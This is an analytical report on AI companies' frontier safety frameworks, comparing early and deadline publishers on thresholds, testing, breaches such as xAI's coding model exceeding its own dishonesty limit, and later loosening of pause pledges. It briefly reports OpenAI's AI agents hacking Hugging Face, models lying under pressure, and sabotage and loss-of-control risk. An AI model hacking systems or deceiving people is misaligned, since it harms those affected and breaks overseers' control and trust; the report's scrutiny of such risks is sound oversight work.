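Meta's framework starts with an outcome the company wants to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected company network. It then describes a scenario that could lead to that outcome and the abilities a model would need to make it possible. It sets out three cyber outcomes and three chemical and biological ones. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score of the twelve for risk modelling, 41%, and xAI the second highest, 31%, though both published for the deadline.

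Meta's approach has the advantage that outsiders can see what the company fears and argue about whether the scenarios are realistic, which is difficult with a threshold such as "meaningful uplift". It is harder to tell whether the approach suits Meta. Asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe might make sense for a company that lets people download its models, since releasing one adds little danger if equally capable models are already available. The test is also convenient for Meta, because a rival's reckless release would raise the level of danger that Meta could accept.

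Meta's framework also has no separate category for loss of control, and it treats automated AI research only as something that might make other dangers worse. It lists the qualities a risk must have to be included, such as being plausible and severe, but does not explain why the excluded risks lack them. Stelling and colleagues gave both Meta and Google DeepMind 10% for justifying their exclusions, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 scored higher.

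xAI departs further from the usual pattern. Most companies ask what a model is able to do. xAI's main limits concern how its models behave on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The system must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when someone asks it neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

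Numbers like these are unusually easy to check for anyone with access to the tests. That counts against the idea that a company publishing for appearances will keep everything vague. But a precise limit can still be weak. A system could be dishonest on 49% of the MASK tests and pass. A low answer rate on a fixed set of questions also doesn't show what a determined attacker could extract by rephrasing the questions.

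The rest of xAI's framework is uneven. Its five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon is the only risk model of its kind that any of the companies has published in a framework. Yet the framework scored 0% for security measures and 5% for reducing risk, the lowest of the twelve. Publishing the risk model suggests that xAI's interest in the subject is more than symbolic, but a company determined to prevent the harm would probably have said more about security and reducing risk.

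xAI's benchmarks also illustrate how much a score depends on the grader. Stelling and colleagues say that no company sets measurable targets for its safeguards, and give a minimum refusal rate as an example of what they want. They gave xAI 0% on this criterion, although a limit of 1 answer in 20 seems close to what they describe.

### Cohere and NVIDIA

Cohere and NVIDIA depart from the pattern by covering a broader range of more ordinary harms. Cohere's framework focuses on its business customers and covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. It explicitly excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because Cohere considers research on these dangers still immature.

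Some of this seems reasonable given Cohere's customers. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications has more reason to worry about discrimination than about pandemics. Cohere also scored highest of the twelve for how it ranks risks, because it assesses both the likelihood and the severity of each harm. But its customers' needs do not explain why the framework lacks a point at which Cohere would stop. A company can set a threshold for biological weapons and expect not to reach it for years, as Anthropic did in 2023. The Seoul commitments include setting thresholds for severe risks, and a framework about other risks does not set them.

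NVIDIA keeps more of the usual dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, and adds large-scale unlawful discrimination. Which dangers apply depends on a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy, which makes sense for a company whose models have many uses. NVIDIA calculates risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear connection between the formula and particular scenarios.

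Multiplying the ratings also handles rare catastrophes poorly. On a hypothetical scale from 1 to 5, a biological attack might rate 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, while a minor error rates 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity. If their observability ratings are equal, both get the same score. A company could manage everyday product risks sensibly this way and still overlook the dangers that safety frameworks exist to prevent.

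NVIDIA did better in other areas, receiving 75% for risk culture, the highest of the twelve, for building attention to risk into engineers' daily work and interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs. Its safety drills also gave it the top score for incident response. These practices are more typical of an established engineering company than of an AI start-up, which suggests that NVIDIA adapted existing procedures instead of copying a rival's framework. Adapting them would have been quicker than writing a new policy, which may help explain its speed.

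### Telling fit from omission

A company's framework may depart from the pattern because the company adapted it to its business, because its models were too weak to need the missing parts, or because it left out whatever was inconvenient. tylerjohnston took the least charitable view in February 2025, when he wrote that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were. That seems too harsh for Meta's scenarios and Amazon's security measures, which are more specific than most of what the early publishers wrote on those subjects, but it is fair about several missing thresholds and halting conditions.

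Companies seldom explain what they leave out of their frameworks, though explanations would help outsiders tell these cases apart. Cohere said why it excluded autonomous models, but Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver all scored 0% for justifying their exclusions. A missing explanation is not proof of bad faith, since Magic and Naver had little outside pressure to publish anything, and a small company may not have anyone to write one.

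Low capability is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because it should stop applying as a company's models improve. Magic explicitly tied its detailed tests to the release of frontier models. If Cohere or NVIDIA still had no capability thresholds after releasing a model that matched the leading ones, low capability would no longer explain their absence.

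## What firms did after publishing

Amazon and Meta published their frameworks around the February 2025 deadline, and both have since reported worrying test results and added safeguards. xAI published its framework at about the same time, but later released a model that broke one of the company's own limits. The early publishers test their leading models more thoroughly than xAI does, though critics say OpenAI and Google have each skipped steps that their frameworks required. The two-stage model predicts that late publishers will follow through less. The public record gives this some support, but much of the evidence comes from one company.

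Most of the evidence comes from system cards, also called model cards, in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Developers write these themselves, so a card mainly shows what a company was willing to report.

### xAI's missed date and broken limit

xAI's first framework was a draft, and the company promised a revised version within three months. The deadline of 10 May 2025 passed without any word from xAI, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so in the meantime xAI had no framework for the models people were already using. xAI (2025) dated the full version 20 August, more than three months late.

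In July, before the full framework appeared, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan asked the company whether a card existed and got no answer (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no details.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the full framework, at least a month after the release. It was the company's first model card, according to the watchdog site AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The card supports Hendrycks's claim that xAI tested Grok 4, but a card published so late can't show that the tests came before the release.

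Under its August framework, xAI could deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 50%. Six days later, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). xAI suggested that its safety training, which taught the model to answer any request without clear harmful intent, may have contributed. It said the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

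The limit, as AI Lab Watch quotes it, makes no exception for coding models. xAI also acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general conversation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (The Midas Project), Gallagher adds that losing control of a model may be more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do. The Information reported the breach after AI Lab Watch pointed it out, though both relied on a figure xAI itself had published.

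The breach may have done little harm. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with whether a model might cause a catastrophe. But the breach is still evidence about sincerity, because xAI had chosen the test itself and set a lenient limit.

xAI's reporting has since improved. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes tests under the framework, and Gallagher reports that one version of that model came in just within the honesty limit, at 49%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company, now also known as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days later and includes tests of whether the model can help with AI research.

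Even a short delay may have broken California law by then. The Midas Project argued that the delay did break the law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Because developers now have a legal duty to report, xAI's better record in 2026 is weaker evidence of a change in attitude than it would have been a year earlier.

### Amazon and Meta reported unwelcome results

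Amazon's framework requires the company to assess severe risks before each release. Its threshold for weapons is high. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That instruction must go beyond what public tools or research already allow.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the first published assessment under Amazon's framework. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, asked Nova Premier 120 biology questions, and three experts scored each answer. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

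Nemesys concluded that the model often showed an ability necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold. Amazon declared the model safe to release.

Amazon published the number of dangerous questions its model answered, which a company that wanted only to look responsible would have had little reason to do. But the results also show how much help a model can give while staying below the threshold Amazon itself set.

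Some of the tests may also have underestimated the model's abilities. In one hacking exercise, Amazon's content filters stopped Nova Premier before it produced working attack code. That is useful evidence about the product customers receive, but someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filters. xAI's method was better in this respect because the company removed its safeguards before testing Grok Code Fast 1 for dangerous knowledge and hacking ability.

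Krishna and colleagues called their biological study exploratory and promised more rigorous ones for later models. Amazon seems to have kept that promise. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemesys tested the next model with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below the overall threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring.

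This is good evidence of follow-through, because a test led the company to change its safeguards even though the model had not crossed the threshold. Amazon's staff wrote both reports, but outsiders reviewed the work on weapons (Nemesys) and on whether the models could automate AI research (METR).

Muse Spark, Meta's leading model in the first half of 2026, was the clearest test of the company's framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta found that the model would reach its "high" risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons if released without safeguards. Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of the attack scenarios in its framework. It added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower" and released the model.

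By its own account, Meta therefore followed the steps in its framework. However, adding safeguards is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a release, and Meta itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The result shows that Meta used its framework, but not what the company would do if the safeguards failed.

### Disputed releases by the early publishers

The early publishers have also been late with system cards. By July 2025, Google (with Gemini 2.5 Pro) and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their cards, as Nolan noted when reporting on Grok 4. xAI's conduct looked worse at the time because it had published nothing for Grok 4. It later published a card, so Grok 4 became another case of late publication, but xAI had also released earlier models without publishing any safety tests.

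Gallagher describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as "High" for cybersecurity, and Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring added safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

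OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that kind of autonomy. If so, its interpretation makes the requirement depend on something the company can't reliably measure. AI safety commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the original wording was unambiguous. If OpenAI had meant the narrower rule all along, it could have written it more clearly, but it's also plausible that it just worded the rule poorly.

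The other dispute concerns Google, which released an updated "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the Deep Think update seems to qualify.

When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. If so, the spokesperson's first answer was wrong,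 but Google may still have run the evaluations it later mentioned.

Gallagher mainly criticises Anthropic for weakening its framework, rather than for skipping a test. But she also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

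Some of those judgements leave room for such pressure. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.7 was below the threshold for automating AI research partly because the official responsible for the framework thought the model could not replace senior researchers. Anthropic was more cautious about biological weapons, requiring the stronger safeguards because it could not be confident that the model was below the lower of its two thresholds.

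Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released a successor to the public only with additional safeguards. But Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, so this restraint is better evidence of caution than of compliance.

### Why a count of breaches would be misleading

Companies that release more models have more chances to break their rules, so a breach count alone doesn't show how careful a company is. Suppose two equally careful companies each have a 10% chance of a breach with every release. One releases ten models a year and the other releases two. The first has a 65% chance of at least one breach that year, and the second has a 19% chance.

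Vague rules also make breaches harder to identify. xAI broke a numerical limit, so there was no dispute about what the limit was, but OpenAI and Google could dispute what their rules meant. Cohere's framework contains no capability threshold to breach, so simply counting breaches would favor companies that promise little.

Watchdogs and journalists also pay more attention to well-known companies. The Midas Project would probably notice a missing system card for a new OpenAI model within hours, but it might take much longer to notice that a smaller developer had skipped an evaluation. It would be fairer to compare companies by checking the same things for each one.

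### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index grades nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. It then gave the results to seven outside experts, who graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

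Risk assessment is the most relevant area because it covers tests that companies have run on their leading models, rather than tests they have promised. Its six indicators include whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw them out, and whether it lets outsiders test a model before release.

The table shows the grades of the seven companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and what each reported about its model's risk level. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the other two companies in the index, also received an F but did not sign.

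| Company | Group | Model | Risk assessment grade | Reported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Could not rule out the lower biological and chemical threshold, so required stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI | Early | GPT-5.5 | C+ | "High" for biology and cybersecurity, but below "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Early | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Below its capability thresholds, but at the warning level for cyberattacks |
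| Meta | Deadline | Muse Spark | D+ | "High" for biology and chemistry before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after |
| xAI | Deadline | Grok 4.1 | D- | No risk level stated |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Non-publisher | GLM-5 | F | None |
| Mistral AI | Non-publisher | Mistral Large 3 | F | None |

The three early publishers have the three highest grades. If grades were unrelated to publication dates, this would happen by chance one time in ten among the five graded companies with frameworks. This is fairly weak evidence, and the comparison includes only two of the seven deadline publishers.

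Meta resembles the early publishers in some ways. It tested Muse Spark for most of the same dangers, ran some of the tests with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests removed, and reached a clear decision under its framework. The index faults Meta for not evaluating manipulation, but OpenAI's entry for manipulation is also blank.

xAI did not report any tests of whether Grok 4.1 could automate AI research, and one reviewer said its assessment had "gaping holes". The reviewers' comments also point to a deeper problem, which is that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. That may help explain how Grok Code Fast 1 came out despite failing the honesty limit.

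However, the index is slightly unfair to xAI. It graded the company on a model from November 2025, although xAI had published the Grok 4.20 card in April 2026. The Grok 4.5 card, which includes tests on AI research, came too late for this edition. xAI also missed a chance to make its case when, for the first time since the index began, it did not answer the survey.

Z.ai and Mistral received failing grades because they reported almost nothing. Z.ai published GLM-5's score on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, but it did not treat the score as a measure of risk. With only two companies lacking a published framework, the difference between an F and xAI's D- is weak evidence on whether publishing one leads a company to test more.

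#### Where the early publishers also fell short

The reviewers gave none of the early publishers a grade above C+ and found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company was already using it widely internally. This delay could matter for dangers that arise before release, such as a model that sabotages research or gives employees bad code.

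The index also found no human uplift trials for any of the nine companies' leading models. These trials are controlled tests of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic had run biology trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but did not repeat them for Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since the system card for GPT-5. An outside laboratory had tested whether models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with laboratory work, but Google reported no new trial for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

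Amazon's study with nearly 800 participants may therefore have gone further than recent work by the early publishers. Krishna and colleagues call it both an uplift study and a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a model cause harm, so it may not fit the index's definition exactly. But Amazon would probably have received some credit for it if the index had included the company.

### Companies outside the index

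The institute selected companies mainly by how capable their models were, and the index leaves out seven of the twelve that published frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere and G42 are deadline publishers, and Naver and Magic are the interim publishers. A company that was left out may still have done testing, as Amazon's reports show. But because of these omissions, the evidence on whether deadline publishers followed through comes mainly from Amazon, Meta and xAI.

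Companies with less capable models may have had nothing to act on. Magic, for example, could keep its promise of detailed tests without running any if it never deployed a frontier coding model. A company can also run every test it promised and find that its models are far below any threshold. Outsiders then learn little about what it would do with a more dangerous model.

Companies can also do real work without publishing results. Hendrycks said xAI had tested Grok 4 at a time when the company had published no results, and Microsoft was reviewing models with OpenAI long before it had a framework. Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. For example, a full account of a biological test could help someone misuse the model. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

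This uncertainty affects early and late adopters differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish long system cards, so outsiders can find both their good work and their mistakes. When a company publishes less, outsiders may miss both. Without access to its internal records, they can't tell whether it is careful, careless or far from its thresholds.

### An earlier test of promises to the White House

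Voluntary commitments to the White House provide another comparison that includes more of the deadline publishers. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on their models' abilities and limits.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about what a company had done. They gave the company a point for each yes they could confirm from its own public documents. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed 75.6% of the time and settled disagreements with their colleagues. The scores are based only on information published by the end of 2024, before any of the deadline publishers had released a framework.

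The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%, while Apple scored 13.3%. Apple had less than six months to act before the cutoff, but both earlier groups had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices better matched the commitments.

Ten of the sixteen companies later signed the Seoul commitments too. The table compares their scores, rounded to whole numbers.

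| Company | Framework group | Joined White House commitments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | Early | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | Early | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | Deadline | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | Deadline | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | Deadline | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | Non-publisher | September 2023 | 53% |
| NVIDIA | Deadline | September 2023 | 50% |
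| Cohere | Deadline | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection AI | Non-publisher | July 2023 | 37% |

#### Signing date or type of company

The gap in scores between the July and September signatories may have little to do with when they signed. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and they have the six highest scores of all sixteen companies. The seventh, Inflection, scored lower than the September average. One company is too little evidence to settle the question, but the pattern is consistent with large developers near the frontier both signing first and doing more.

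The commitments also suited some companies better than others. Several September signatories mainly build products on other companies' models, so a promise to protect model weights might have little relevance to them. Other promises were unusually easy for such companies to meet, and many received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they did not make models that produced either.

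The early publishers' lead is harder to explain this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 80%, compared with 69% for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. All six signed in July 2023 and belonged to the Forum, so neither the signing date nor membership explains the difference. If the scores were unrelated to when the companies published their frameworks, the early publishers would take the top three places among these six one time in twenty.

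This supports the prediction about follow-through better than the comparison between signing rounds does. But there are only six companies, and the early publishers may have led because they had more advanced models. Wang and colleagues also drew evidence from safety frameworks, which may have helped the three companies that already had them.

The two-stage model also suggests that the gap should be widest on the promises outsiders find hardest to check, and the scores broadly fit this. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is easy to check and good for sales. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, which outsiders can hardly check at all. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had all signed in July 2023.

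Yet a zero for security means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company may avoid describing its defences because the details would help a thief, and most of these commitments did not include a promise to publish proof. The early publishers may have protected their models better than Meta or NVIDIA did, or they may only have been more willing to describe their defences.

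## How frameworks were revised

All three early publishers have loosened their frameworks, and they did so about as soon after publishing as two of the deadline publishers, Meta and xAI. Each of the five weakened at least one important commitment within about a year and a half of publishing. Several other deadline publishers seem to have changed nothing, which could mean that their commitments are stable or that nobody is using them.

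A company can revise its framework without weakening its commitments. The Seoul commitments allow changes that companies explain publicly. Tests for dangerous capabilities also go out of date quickly, so a company that never changed its tests might be following its framework badly.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required stronger safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold. If Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It also promised not to train equally capable models without the stronger security. For a model that turned out to be that capable partway through training, the policy stated that "we will pause training" until the security was ready.

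Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe.

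Suppose Anthropic and one careless rival are each about to finish a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop until its safeguards were ready, unless it used a footnote that let it lower them in response to such a rival. Under version 3.0, it would not have to delay, because it has no clear lead and its rival has no strong safeguards. It would have to explain in a public risk report why it went ahead. If its case depended heavily on the danger other companies' models already posed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy, would have to approve the report.

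The footnote meant that the old promise was never absolute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the footnote's history. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, version 2.0 widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause lasted 29 months and had this broad exception for the last 16.

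Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not remove any safeguards already in place.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that a company pausing alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models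 were available by the time the trial ended.

Its two other reasons were that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. As an example, it cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic more bluntly blamed "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation.

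The timing suggests another pressure, the growing difficulty of showing that a model was below a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had still done some of the work for such a case voluntarily, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

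Something similar had happened in May 2025, when version 2.2 stopped requiring the stronger security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first brought the standard into force.

#### What critics said

Williams and Freund were critical of version 3.0 at first. They argued that a pause would have signaled danger more credibly than a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release. They also thought Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. They added that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. They said it could also have made less demanding promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such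 as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

Williams and Freund came to see Anthropic's change more favourably because they thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. Williams and Freund had never thought an actual pause was likely, and preferred a company that admitted this.

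Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

The later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are mixed. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still choose to pause, and by version 3.4 the policy said the company "would strongly consider" pausing even where no rule requires it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires that at least 200 employees receive a fully unredacted report, down from all staff with ordinary clearance. Version 3.4 dates from July 2026 and is the newest in METR's *Published company policies*.

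### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old ratings already took safeguards into account. Under the second framework, OpenAI rates a model's capabilities and then separately assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, so the same model with the same safeguards might pass under both frameworks.

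The clause on competitors loosens the framework more clearly. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to one careless company, and Anthropic's footnote had no equivalent.

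OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, as a severe risk. Its framework says that many of these problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the first version included a commitment to have a team look for new kinds of risk, and that the revised version doesn't.

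In the new version of its framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to inform its criteria for which dangers to track. Meta had published at the deadline, only two months earlier. Early publishers' current frameworks therefore contain some later material.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a later version of the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on its legal obligations that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

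#### The pause in August 2026

Version 2 still required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had judged Astra, an unreleased model, to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused parts of its development work for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety.

It is unclear how much the framework had to do with the pause. A September 2026 article in Fortune says OpenAI paused some training because its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The article connects Astra's abilities with tighter internal security, not with the pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses that the slowdown was not a freeze on development. Whether two weeks was long enough to satisfy the framework depends on whether OpenAI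 had specified the necessary safeguards by then.

The episode is still some of the best evidence that an early publisher's framework could affect an expensive decision. A company that adopted its framework only for appearances would have had little reason to declare its own model "Critical", although the announcement also advertised the model's power.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares successive versions of the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks, which both companies revised while SaferAI was grading them. Both companies' scores fell on several criteria because of changes in the new versions.

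| Framework | Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Updating the argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold for speeding up AI research | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Compares with "historical rates" and gives no figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Who oversees decisions | Names three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" |
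| xAI, February to August 2025 | Testing of safeguards by outsiders | Commits to it | No commitment |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Telling law enforcement about a threat | Would do so "immediately" | "may notify" |

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 also lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing the risk it adds with the risk from competitors' models. Version 2.0 had no such provision. However, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with expanding the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of its models.

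xAI's change is harder to count as a broken promise because the February text was a draft for future models. A company might write a draft generously and then have its lawyers remove whatever it could not guarantee. The August text also contained numerical limits on dangerous answers and dishonesty, so xAI had not made everything vaguer.

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that such comparisons are limited, since a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or may have learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed. But they found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind or xAI, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies learned from experience or retreated from their commitments. They contrast this with Anthropic's version 3.0, which gave up more but came with a long public explanation.

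According to the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledges depend on competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The index also credits Meta with describing in more detail how its models might cause harm and with adding provisions on loss of control, which Meta's first framework did not treat as a separate danger. Like Google DeepMind, Meta seems to have covered more risks while promising less about stopping.

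### Early publishers did not hold out longer

The table shows how soon each company loosened an important commitment after first publishing.

| Company | Group | What it loosened | Months after first publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | Widened its exception for careless rivals | 13 |
| Anthropic | Early | Withdrew its promise to pause | 29 |
| OpenAI | Early | Allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival lacked them | 16 |
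| Google DeepMind | Early | Allowed comparisons with competitors to justify a release | At most 17 |
| Meta | Deadline | Weakened its pledge to pause | At most 16 |
| xAI | Deadline | Dropped its promise of outside testing of safeguards | 6 |

These changes are not equally serious, so the number of months before each one is only a rough guide. Anthropic kept its promise to pause in place for 29 months, longer than any deadline publisher has had a framework, so it is not yet known whether a deadline publisher would keep such a promise for as long. But over the length of time that both groups have had frameworks, the early publishers did not clearly go longer before making such changes.

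The index's list of companies that loosened their pause pledges is no more conclusive. It includes all three early publishers and one of the two deadline publishers that the institute graded. If four of those five companies were picked at random, all three early publishers would be among them two times in five. xAI had never made a firm pledge to pause, so its absence from the list doesn't show firmness.

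By mid-2026 the leading companies were more willing to discuss a joint pause than a unilateral one. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Every offer depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify, and none of the companies committed to stopping first.

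### Frameworks that stayed the same

Of the companies that published their frameworks at the deadline, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere and G42 are the most likely never to have revised them. Only Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and METR's December 2025 survey gives version numbers only for the companies that published early.

The five may still have changed their texts, because a company can edit a document without numbering or announcing the new version. METR credited NVIDIA and Cohere with more elements in December 2025 than in March, so either the companies added something or METR read the same text more generously.

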